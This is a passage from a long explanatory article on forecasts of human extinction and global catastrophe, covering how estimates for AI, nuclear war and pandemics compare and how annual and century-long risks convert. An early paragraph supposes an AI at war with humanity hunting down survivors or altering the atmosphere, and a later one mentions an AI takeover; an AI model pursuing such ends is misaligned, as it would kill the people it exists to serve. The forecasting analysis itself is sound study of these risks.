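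The teams disagreed about whether AI is different from other threats. Sceptics doubted that an AI would bother to search every island and jungle village. One team compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate because they would not threaten it. Others replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, and that it might kill people without looking for them, for example by reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold.

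How far an estimate falls depends heavily on whether killing remote people takes extra effort. Nuclear weapons are limited in number, and whoever fires them has little reason to target sparsely populated places. A pathogen has to spread from host to host, which becomes harder as people die or hide. Both are therefore least likely to reach the most isolated people. An AI that altered the atmosphere would reach them too, and an AI that aimed to kill everyone could keep searching for survivors. Forecasters who take those possibilities seriously will expect a large share of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, while those who find them far-fetched will expect a share much closer to that for nuclear war.

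A good part of the fall in estimates may also come at the highest death tolls. Hadshar compares the XPT with two forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of the population by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that it would kill more than 95%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 95% only about halved the estimate. But a 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive, and Hadshar's table lists the 1.9% figure beside estimates of extinction. The Metaculus forecasters might have given a far lower number if the question had required all but 5,000 people to die.

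### Why a borrowed factor goes wrong

The ratio between catastrophe and extinction estimates varies by threat, so an overall ratio can't reliably convert one into the other. Superforecasters' catastrophe estimate for all causes together is about 9 times their extinction estimate. Dividing their catastrophe estimate for nuclear weapons by 9 gives a 0.44% chance of extinction, six times their actual estimate. The same method gives 0.11% for natural pathogens, about 60 times their actual estimate, and 0.24% for AI, which is too low.

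Using a separate ratio for each cause is better, but the ratio still depends on whose estimates are used. Hadshar reports separate figures for the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers. Their median for an AI catastrophe was 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for superforecasters as a whole, but their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the whole group's. Extinction was therefore about 21 times less likely than catastrophe by these 16 people's medians, and about 6 times less likely by the full group's. For the five AI experts who did best on the same measure, the medians were 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, a ratio of about 12, though medians from only five people are weak evidence.

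The size of the fall also depends on the deadline. As the required death toll rises, superforecasters' AI estimates fall by a factor of about 100 for 2030 and 24 for 2050, so a ratio calculated for 2100 can't simply be applied to an earlier date. One possible explanation is that an early AI disaster would probably involve weaker systems, which might kill many people but would be unlikely to kill everyone.

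The smaller figure in each ratio is also the less reliable one. As Karger says in the same interview, nobody knows the best way to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement in a personal capacity, thought the answer format probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or more settled views. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would make a big difference.

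If using percentages did raise the participants' lowest estimates, the estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons should fall more steeply than the table shows. The AI figures would probably change less, because 0.38% is closer to the percentages people are used to thinking about. The contrast between AI and the other causes would then be even greater.

### How little “catastrophic” can require

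The XPT's lower threshold was 800 million deaths, but many recent surveys count far smaller events as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the widest-ranging example, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons.

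The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each rated only those in their own area. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

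If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These were the five that they expected to do the most harm on average:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
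| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

A million deaths is one eight-hundredth of the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. The financial threshold of $100 billion is thousands of times smaller than the cost of halving world output for a decade, the economic standard that Bostrom has used. The researchers originally set this threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that.

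Forecasters can count past events that killed a million people, but they can never do the same for human extinction. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various causes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. For natural pandemics, they could start from four examples in the past century, including COVID and HIV/AIDS, and they settled on 22%. They gave 23% for war, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. Their individual answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. Most adults have lived through a pandemic that killed a million people, so 22% over ten years is easy to believe whatever one thinks about human extinction.

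Samotsvety counted only deaths, while Saeri and colleagues let several kinds of harm qualify for the same category. An expert who gave false information 13 points out of 100 may have been thinking of a financial panic, the fall of many democracies or a large number of deaths, and the score doesn't show which. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong in a category with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. In their survey, even a regime that amounted to an existential catastrophe would be in the same category as a $100 billion loss.

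The headline finding is easy to repeat without these details. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own web page, lists the finding about 18 of 24 risks first among its takeaways and defines "catastrophic" further down. A reader who knew the word from the XPT could take the study to mean that experts give each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of killing 800 million people by 2030.

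The XPT's AI experts put the chance of that many deaths from AI by 2030 at 0.35%, about one-sixtieth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite their own more lenient definition as one reason the tournament's figures were lower. The figures also differ partly because their experts answered three years later, after rapid progress in AI, and because they reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise much more than they would raise a median.

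The higher death toll could explain far more than a factor of two in the sixtyfold difference, even though the 2008 survey's median for AI only halved between a million deaths and a billion. The 2008 question was about superintelligent AI, which respondents apparently expected to kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The experts in 2025 were also thinking about cyberattacks, and a cyberattack that kills a million people is much easier to imagine than one that kills a billion. An outcome could also count as "catastrophic" because of financial or political harm, which would explain more of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

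## Converting between a year, a century and "by 2100"

Comparing a yearly risk with a risk for a century requires a formula and an assumption about how the risk is spread over the century. The usual assumption is constant hazard, which means that the event is equally likely in every year, given that it hasn't already happened.

### The formulas

Let λ be the hazard rate per year, and cut a period of T years into n equal slices. If the slices are short, the chance that the event happens in any one of them, given that it hasn't happened yet, is about λT/n. The chance of getting through all n slices is then about

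(1 − λT/n)<sup>n</sup>

This gets closer and closer to exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter, so exp(−λT) is the probability of surviving the whole period. The probability P that the event happens at some point during the period is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Anyone who knows P and T can work backwards to the hazard rate, λ = −ln(1 − P)/T, and apply it to a different period of T′ years. The two steps combine into one formula:

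P′ = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>T′/T</sup>

The survival probability for the new period is the survival probability for the original period raised to the power of the new period divided by the old one, and the risk for the new period is 1 minus that result.

Wells's 0.3–0.4% a year has a midpoint of 0.35%. At that rate, the chance of surviving one year is 0.9965 and the chance of surviving a century is 0.9965<sup>100</sup>, or 0.704, so the risk over a century is 29.6%. Multiplying 0.35% by 100 gives 35%, which is too high for the same reason that 20% was too high for the bridge.

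Leslie's 70% chance of surviving five centuries can be converted the other way, to a shorter period. A century is a fifth of that time, and 0.7<sup>1/5</sup> is 0.931, so his risk per century is 6.9%. Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 over 100 years leaves a survival probability of 5/6. The hundredth root of 5/6 is 0.9982, so the yearly risk is 0.18%.

### When multiplying is good enough

| Risk per year | Multiplied by 100 | Correct figure for a century |
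|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.995% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.35% | 35% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 200% | 86.7% |

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years works well as long as the answer is small. When multiplication gives 10%, the correct figure is about 9.5%, and when it gives 20%, the correct figure is about 18%. Above that the error grows quickly, and eventually multiplication gives probabilities above 100%.

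Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* puts the chance of nuclear conflict or an accident by 2100 at 1 in 33 if the yearly probability fell to 0.04%. Multiplying 0.04% by about 75 years gives the same answer. At 5% a year, the report describes nuclear weapons use before the end of the century as almost certain. Compounding 5% over 75 years gives about 98%, while multiplying gives a meaningless 375%.

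Multiplying a very rare event's annual probability by 100 gives approximately its probability over a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of driving humanity extinct in any year, which is less than 1 in 8,700 per century. He also reports Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over a century. Ord's figure is therefore at least 290 times as high, but comparing the two published figures without converting them would give a factor of 29,000.

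Dividing a large long-run risk by the number of years gives a yearly risk that is too low. Rees gave our civilisation a 50% chance of falling in the 97 years from 2003 to 2100. Dividing 50% by 97 gives 0.52% a year, but that yearly risk would compound to only about 40% by 2100. The correct yearly rate is 0.71%.

### What an unconverted list hides

Aird's database lists Ord's estimate of a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century. A few rows below, it lists an estimate of about 0.29% a year by David Denkenberger of ALLFED, a group that researches how to feed people after global disasters. At a constant rate, 0.29% a year compounds to about 25% a century, which is about 250 times Ord's figure, although the listed percentages differ only by a factor of about three.

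Even after the conversion, the two figures measure different things. Denkenberger's is the expected reduction in humanity's future potential, while Ord's is the probability of a catastrophe. Denkenberger multiplied a yearly probability of nuclear war by an estimate of how much damage a war would do to the long-term future. He took the damage estimate from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got about 0.051% a year, or 5% a century. The two versions differ by a factor of five, so the inputs matter a great deal, but even Sandberg's result is 50 times Ord's figure.

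Converting two estimates to the same period can also bring them closer together. The database has a yearly estimate of 0.00019% for an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism, by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is about 17,500 times as high, but it covers a century. Converting the yearly estimate to a century reduces the ratio to about 175, which is still a very large disagreement.

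Someone reading the database can see the words "annual probability" beside an entry, but software may miss them. The machine-readable copy, *xrisk questions*, stores each estimate as a pair of probabilities, one for "Yes" and one for "No", and gives the period only in the text of a question, if at all. Wells's entry has 0.0035 for "Yes", so a program that sorted the entries by their "Yes" values would place this annual figure among the optimistic estimates.

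### A copy with the periods converted

To address this problem, a copy of Aird's database restates eight estimates of total risk as risks per century. Extra columns give the number of years each estimate covers and its equivalents per year and per century. This is a partial harmonization because it changes only the period. Full harmonization would also restate the estimates for the same outcome and under the same conditions.

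The eight converted rows are the estimates by Ord, Wells, Leslie and Rees, the 2008 Oxford survey, a Metaculus forecast, an estimate by the philosopher Will MacAskill, and one by Fergus Simpson, who wrote a paper reviving the doomsday argument. Denkenberger's 0.29% is still in its original form.

| Estimate | As stated | Years covered | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, end of present civilisation | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.1% |
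| Wells, extinction | 0.35% | 1 | 0.35% | 29.6% |
| 2008 Oxford survey, extinction | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Simpson, global catastrophic risk | 0.2% | 1 | 0.20% | 18.1% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17.0% |
| Leslie, extinction | 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| MacAskill, existential risk | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Metaculus, extinction | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |

Five of the eight figures hardly change, because they already covered 80 to 100 years. Of the other three, Leslie drops from second to sixth, Wells rises from seventh to second, and Simpson rises from last to fourth.

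These three conversions also depend most on the assumption of constant hazard. Leslie's 30% over five centuries is compatible with any risk from zero to 30% in the first century, and it converts to 6.9% per century only if every century is equally dangerous. The copied figures for Wells and Simpson apply a one-year rate to a hundred years.

Wells may not have meant his rate to stay constant from one calendar year to the next. Wells, in *Apocalypse When?*, starts from random hazard rates and then brings in humanity's own record of survival. According to This Week @ UCSD (2009), he gave the human race a half-life of 8.6 billion "people centuries", a unit that works like man-hours. A half-life in that unit makes the hazard rate proportional to the number of people alive. With 6.8 billion people, roughly the population in 2009, the yearly risk would be about 0.55%, and with 10 billion it would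 be about 0.8%. A growing population would push the true figure for the century above what a constant rate gives. (The 0.55% is also higher than the 0.3–0.4% in the database, so the two figures may rest on different assumptions.)

The copy also treats Leslie's 30% and Rees's 50% as best guesses, although both were minimums. Three estimates show error messages because they have no number of years, although one of them is explicitly for "the next century". For Metaculus, the copy uses the median forecast of 1% rather than the mean of 8%. Converting the period changes the median only from 1% to 1.25% per century, while using the mean would have given 9.9%.

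In discussing the doomsday argument, Beard and colleagues point out that researchers could show how much their assumptions matter by repeating a calculation with different ones, but seldom do. The copy also gives only one answer per estimate. That is fine for Ord and the 2008 survey, but for Leslie a range from zero to 30% would be more informative.

### Fixed end dates

Many estimates run to a fixed date, usually 2100, so the period they cover gets shorter every year. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents in July 2008 gave a median of 19% for extinction from any cause before 2100. Of the 92 years this covered, only 74 are left in 2026, and at the same hazard rate the risk is

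1 − 0.81<sup>74/92</sup> = 15.6%

About 4 of the original 19 percentage points covered the risk from 2008 to 2026. Humanity had a 96% chance of surviving those years on this view, and it did, so the risk from 2026 to 2100 is 15 divided by 96, or 15.6%. If humanity survives to 2090, the remaining risk would be 2.3%.

A 19% risk by 2100 estimated in 2008 and a 15.6% risk estimated in 2026 imply the same hazard rate, so a respondent who gave both figures would not have become more optimistic. A respondent who said 19% both times would have become more pessimistic, because fitting the same risk into 74 years instead of 92 takes a hazard rate about a quarter higher. People who compare "risk by 2100" across surveys need to allow for the shrinking period, especially as 2100 gets closer.

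A table in *Nuclear weapons*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, restates the survey's 30% for nuclear wars killing at least a million people as 25.6% by 2100. The restated figure is lower because its period begins in about 2024 instead of 2008. Both numbers are right, but a reader comparing them could easily mistake the difference for an error.

A mismatch of a few years is often harmless. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, lists the survey's 19% risk by 2100 alongside a 9.5% risk by 2107. The 9.5% is the cumulative risk over a century from the 0.1% a year that Nicholas Stern assumed in his climate review. Converting the survey's figure to a 100-year period raises it only to 20.5%.

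These conversions assume a constant hazard. If most of the danger comes with the arrival of advanced AI, and that hasn't happened yet, the years that have passed may account for very little of the total risk.

### When the rate is a guess

The formulas treat the hazard rate as known, but for most of these threats it is a guess. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) shared figures by the researcher Max Roser on how a yearly risk of nuclear war builds up over time, with a warning not to take them as very exact "with respect to event independence and the like". Compounding a best guess without accounting for uncertainty about the rate makes the long-run risk too high.

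Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with even odds on each. The risk over a century is 9.5% at the lower rate and 85.3% at the higher one, so her estimate for the century should be the average of those two, 47%. Compounding her average yearly risk of 1% would give 63%, which is too high.

Raising the annual probability of war from 1% to 1.9% adds less to the century's risk than lowering it from 1% to 0.1% removes. At 1.9% a year, a war has probably happened long before the century is over, so the later years add little to the total.

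A hundred years of peace would lower her forecast. A peaceful century is about six times as likely at the low rate as at the high one, so she would then be 86% confident in the low rate and would put the chance of war in the following year at 0.35%. Compounding 1% a year assumes that she would still say 1% after a century without a war.

The same thing happens in the copy of Aird's database. Its eight yearly risks have a mean of 0.22%, which compounds to 19.9% per century, while its eight per-century risks have a mean of 18.2%. The gap is small, but compounding the mean yearly risk still overstates the mean risk per century.

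Most forecasters have a whole spread of possible rates in mind. A simple model for that case treats the forecast as if it came from a record of past events. Take someone who gives a 5% chance of nuclear war next year, with as much confidence as if she had watched for 20 years and seen one war. After a quiet year she has one war in 21 years, then one in 22, and her forecast falls a little each time. After 40 quiet years it is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Her chance of no war in the whole century is

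19/20 × 20/21 × … × 118/119 = 19/119 = 16%

If a forecaster were certain that the chance of war was 5% each year, the chance of a century without war would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%. Statisticians call models of this kind exchangeable because the probability of a record depends on how many wars it contains, not on their order.

With a more realistic starting forecast of 1%, the answer still depends on how much evidence there is behind it:

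- If the forecaster is certain of the rate, the chance of war within a century is 63%.
- If the forecast is as firm as a record of ten wars in 1,000 years, the chance is 62%.
- If it is only as firm as a record of one war in 100 years, the chance is 50%.

The forecast for next year is the same in all three cases, and published forecasts rarely include enough information to tell which case applies. Compounding the annual rate is safe when researchers have a record much longer than the period they want to cover, as with asteroid impacts. It is also safe when the risk is tiny. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.019%, for example, the risk over a century is about 1% by either method. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters a good deal for the chance of a nuclear war, but hardly at all for Ord's 0.1% estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

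### Short forecasts stretched to 2100

The 80,000 Hours guide converts eight estimates of the chance of some kind of nuclear attack or war to a yearly risk and a risk by 2100. These are four of them:

| Event | Period of the original forecast | Per year | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's nuclear weapon kills at least one person (Good Judgment Inc) | 2018–2021 | 0.40% | 26.1% |
| Nuclear attack (Lugar survey) | 2004–2014 | 2.21% | 81.5% |
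| Nuclear detonation as an act of war (Metaculus) | 2024–2050 | 0.92% | 50.2% |
| Nuclear war killing at least 1 million people (2008 Oxford survey) | 2008–2100 | 0.39% | 25.6% |

The guide assumes that the years are independent, which it calls "a decent but imperfect assumption", and says that this may inflate the results for forecasts that originally covered a short period. The first row extends a forecast from about three years to about 76, so almost all of its 26.1% comes from the assumption. The conversion in the last row only removed the years that had already passed.

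The most alarming figure in the table, 81.5%, is also the most doubtful. It comes from the Lugar survey of experts on nuclear threats, which US senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. The survey's 20% chance of an attack within ten years corresponds to a rate of 2.21% a year. No such attack happened in those ten years or the next ten, but the conversion to 81.5% still uses the original rate.

The exchangeable model shows roughly how much this matters. A 20% chance over ten years is consistent with a belief about as firm as one based on a record of one attack in 41 years. After 20 more years without an attack, the model gives a 56% chance of one by 2100. We don't know how firm the experts' beliefs are, and firmer beliefs would bring the result closer to 81.5%.

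Another of the eight estimates, from a 2021 report by the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, is a yearly risk of 1%, which the guide converts to 53% by 2100. If the evidence for that 1% is only as strong as a record of one war in 100 years, the chance of nuclear war by 2100 falls to 43%, making it less likely than not. Open Nuclear Network also says that a yearly risk of 1% would make nuclear use more likely than not, but its conversion is fair because it describes what would follow if the risk really were 1% every year.

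The guide's table also mixes outcomes, from a single death to a million. In it, the chance that a state's nuclear weapon kills anybody is 26.1%, barely above the 25.6% for a nuclear war that kills a million people. A single forecaster is unlikely to give both figures, because together they imply that nearly every nuclear detonation by a state would kill a million people. The two figures come from different people in different years, and converting them to the same period doesn't correct for that.

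### Working back to a yearly rate

Converting a long-run figure to a yearly rate has the opposite problem. If the forecaster who gives even odds to yearly risks of 0.1% and 1.9% publishes only her 47% for the century, the formula converts it to 0.64% a year. Her forecast for next year is 1%, and after a century of peace it would be 0.35%. The 0.64% is a kind of average over the period, too low for the early years and too high for the late ones. A reader who used it to judge how urgent the problem is would underestimate the risk she sees now by more than a third.

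How a forecaster arrived at the long-run figure also matters. Many people find it easier to think about one year than a hundred, and some published figures for a century may be compounded from yearly guesses. If so, the formula recovers the original guess, turning 63% back into 1%. But the 63% is then doubtful, because compounding the guess treats the yearly rate as certain, and the forecaster probably isn't that sure of it. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the forecaster compounded a yearly guess or estimated the risk over the century directly.

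A second forecast from the same person can help show what she assumes about the rate. Someone who gives 1% for next year and 47% for the century can't be assuming a constant, known rate. She may be unsure of the rate, or sure of it but expecting it to fall, perhaps because she thinks countries will disarm. Both explanations fit these numbers, but they call for different revisions later. After 50 years of peace, a forecaster who was unsure of the rate should lower her estimate because of the peace itself, while one who expected disarmament would first have to check whether any country had disarmed.

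## Risk concentrated in a transition to advanced AI

A constant hazard rate suits continuing risk, which lasts as long as the situation that creates it. Nuclear war, for example, stays possible for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons, so the total risk builds up over time. Transition risk comes from going through a change once, such as the arrival of advanced AI. If humanity gets through the change safely, more time adds no further transition risk.

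Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling the two kinds "state risks" and "step risks". McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applied it to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. He expects total existential risk to rise steeply when someone builds the first such system, and then probably to stop rising. By then, either the catastrophe has happened, or the system does what people want and is powerful enough to remove the other threats. The second possibility assumes a lot, since a harmless system might not be able, or allowed, to stop everyone else from doing harm.

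### Chance of arrival times chance of catastrophe

In the simplest version of the transition model, the risk from AI up to a date t is

P(t) = A(t) × q

where A(t) is the chance that advanced AI has arrived by t and q is the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. Suppose q is 10%, and advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and half that chance, 40%, of arriving by 2050. The risk is then 4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. It never goes above 10%, however long the period, because even if advanced AI is certain to arrive there is still a 90% chance that all goes well.

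A reader who sees only the 8% by 2100 might convert it to other periods with the constant-hazard formula. Counting from 2026, the results are:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | 4% | 8% | At most 10% |
| Constant hazard | 2.7% | 8% | 68% |

The conversion is a third too low for 2050 and about seven times too high for the millennium. It assumes a constant hazard, so surviving one century doesn't make the next any safer. In the transition model, if humanity survives to the year 3000, it has very probably already come through the arrival of advanced AI and faces no further risk from it.

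The opposite error is to extend a yearly rate from the transition to a whole century. If the risk is 2% a year during a five-year transition, the total is 9.6%, but the same rate over a century gives 87%. Anyone who publishes a yearly risk for AI therefore needs to say how many years it applies to. Spreading the 9.6% evenly over a century is also misleading, because it gives about 0.1% a year, which is a twentieth of the rate during the transition and too high for the other 95 years.

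### Arrival forecasts from 2026

The 80% and the 40% are close to what experts now expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from LEAP, the institute's recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

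If that happens at all, the median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives the chance of arrival by each date, and multiplying again by q gives the risk:

| Date | Chance that AGI has arrived | Arrival rate since the previous date | Risk if q is 10% | Catastrophe rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 1.7% a year | 2% | 0.16% a year |
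| 2050 | 40% | 2.6% a year | 4% | 0.19% a year |
| 2065 | 60% | 2.7% a year | 6% | 0.14% a year |
| 2100 | 80% | 2.0% a year | 8% | 0.06% a year |

The catastrophe rate in the last column hardly changes before 2065, although the model puts all of the danger at the moment AGI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, so the forecast spreads the danger over several decades. A level rate in someone's forecasts is therefore no evidence that they see AI as a continuing risk, since they might expect one dangerous moment and have little idea when it will come. The rate falls after 2065 because by then AGI has arrived safely in most of the futures without a catastrophe.

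People with firmer views about when advanced AI will arrive will have risk rates that vary much more over time. Someone who is sure it will arrive by 2035 and puts q at 10% should give a risk of 10% by both 2035 and 2100. Converting her 2100 figure to 2035 at a constant hazard gives 1.3%.

The danger may also come from superintelligence rather than from AGI as the survey defines it. McAleese reports a 2014 survey of experts in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of machines that can do most human jobs, and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years. If q applies to superintelligence, the 4% in the table is for a date after 2050, perhaps well after.

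### When the danger depends on the date

The formula uses the same q no matter when advanced AI arrives. McAleese thinks the date matters a lot, because alignment research takes time. He guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that probability by about one percentage point. At that pace, the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He calls both numbers very uncertain and hopes only that they are right to within a factor of ten.

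Combining his guesses with the LEAP dates, and treating AGI as if it were superintelligence, gives a total risk of about 16% by 2100. About four-fifths of that risk (13 percentage points) falls before 2050, compared with half under a fixed q, because AGI is likely to arrive early, when the world would be badly prepared for it. Two people could agree on the risk by 2100 and on every arrival date and still disagree widely about the risk over the next 25 years.

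A falling q also means that delay can reduce the total risk. McAleese compares the one-point fall in q from each extra year of alignment research with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. He takes Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks, or 0.0001% a year, which is negligible. Ord's estimates for all causes other than AI add up to about 9% per century. If that risk is spread evenly, it is a little under 0.1% a year, and the benefit of waiting is still about ten times the added risk. But the risk may not be spread evenly. McAleese expects that other technologies, such as synthetic biology, could bring transition risks of their own, and a delay long enough to reach one of those transitions would add far more risk than an average year of waiting.

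### Yearly rates behind the XPT forecasts

Anyone who has forecasts for two dates can calculate the hazard rate between them. If the risk is P₁ by the first date and P₂ by the second, the average yearly rate is

λ = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (number of years between them)

Hadshar lists the XPT's medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' median probability of a 10% catastrophe caused by AI was 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, so the rate over those 50 years is ln(0.9927/0.9787)/50, or 0.028% a year. The table shows the rates for all three periods, the first of which starts at the end of October 2022, when participants stopped updating their forecasts.

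| 10% catastrophe | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Natural causes other than disease, superforecasters | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |

The superforecasters' rate for AI rises about thirtyfold after 2030 and then stays nearly level for the rest of the century, while their rate for nuclear weapons is roughly flat throughout. Converting their 2100 forecasts to 2030 by assuming a constant hazard therefore works reasonably well for nuclear weapons, giving 0.43% when they forecast 0.50%, but for AI it gives 0.22% when they forecast 0.01%.

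The bottom row is a rough check on how much to read into the others. Its rate doubles after 2030, although asteroids and volcanoes will be no more dangerous in 2040 than they are now, so a factor of two between periods may mean nothing. The nuclear rate's fall of a third after 2050 is a smaller change, as is the fall in the superforecasters' rate for AI. A thirtyfold rise is clearly too large to dismiss in the same way.

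The rise is consistent with a danger from systems that nobody has built yet. The level rate after 2050 is harder to interpret because, as with the LEAP dates, it could reflect either a continuing risk or a single transition with an uncertain date.

Extinction forecasts follow a different pattern, with the superforecasters' rate for extinction by AI still rising after 2050, to nearly five times its level in the 2030s and 2040s. Their rate for extinction by nuclear weapons also rises, about tenfold between the first period and the last. Perhaps some superforecasters expect deadlier arsenals later in the century. But the figures for 2030 are 0.001% or less, and people are not good at choosing between tiny probabilities.

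### Medians and the people behind them

Like the ratios between catastrophe and extinction estimates, these rates come from group medians and may not describe any one forecaster. Suppose three forecasters each expect one dangerous period, with no risk before or after it. The first puts the risk at 4% by 2030, the second at 2% between 2030 and 2050, and the third at 3% between 2050 and 2100. Their median cumulative risks are 0% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. A reader would conclude that the typical forecaster sees danger in both of the later periods, but each of the three sees danger in only one period.

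Calculating each participant's own rates first and then taking the median of those would be better, but the published medians don't allow that. Hadshar reports another set of questions that address the issue more directly. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200.

The median superforecaster answered 1% and 3%. That puts two-thirds of the risk in the 22nd century, at least 30 years after AGI arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a short transition. The AI experts answered 6% and 7%, which puts nearly all of the risk before 2100. These answers suggest that the experts see AI mostly as a transition risk, while the superforecasters see it mostly as a continuing one. Comparing only their figures for 2100 would not reveal this disagreement.

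I would not put much weight on the experts' estimates if rewording the question can change them so easily. When the same survey replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, the experts answered 3% and 5%, and two-fifths of the risk moved into the 22nd century. The survey also had only 23 experts.

### Rapid progress by 2030

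A later round of LEAP comes closer to separating the date from the danger, because it fixed the pace of progress in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round of May and June 2026, in which panellists gave the chance that AI would directly cause a 10% catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, it is still only a capable assistant. These were the experts' medians:

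| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

In the rapid scenario, half of the 10% risk falls after 2050. The yearly rate is about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% from then on. If the danger lay in a short transition, nearly all of the risk should fall around 2030 or in the few years after it. Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive can't explain much of this spread, because the scenario assumes that AI will be superhuman by 2030.

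Some of the delay could come from how the outcome is defined. An AI takeover in the 2030s that killed few people at first would count only when the deaths came, if they ever did. Some experts may also expect a long gap between AI that matches people and AI that could defeat them. These are also medians, so they may combine the answers of experts who fear the 2030s with those of others who fear the 2080s. Even so, the experts' own dates don't support reading the 10% as risk confined to a brief transition.

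The difference between the scenarios does fit one part of McAleese's account. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which would make q depend on the date. The slow scenario may also have a lower total simply because advanced AI is less likely to arrive this century.

### Risk per century or risk per transition

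Philosophers have debated the choice between the two kinds of risk over very long periods, where it matters most. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this reduction is larger than it looks.

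Thorstad's argument depends on how the risk per century compounds over a very long future. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving them all at a constant rate, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many of the people Thorstad is answering put it at 15–20% for this century. Even this tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require the risk per century to fall by a factor of about a hundred thousand and stay that low through ages that nobody alive today can influence.

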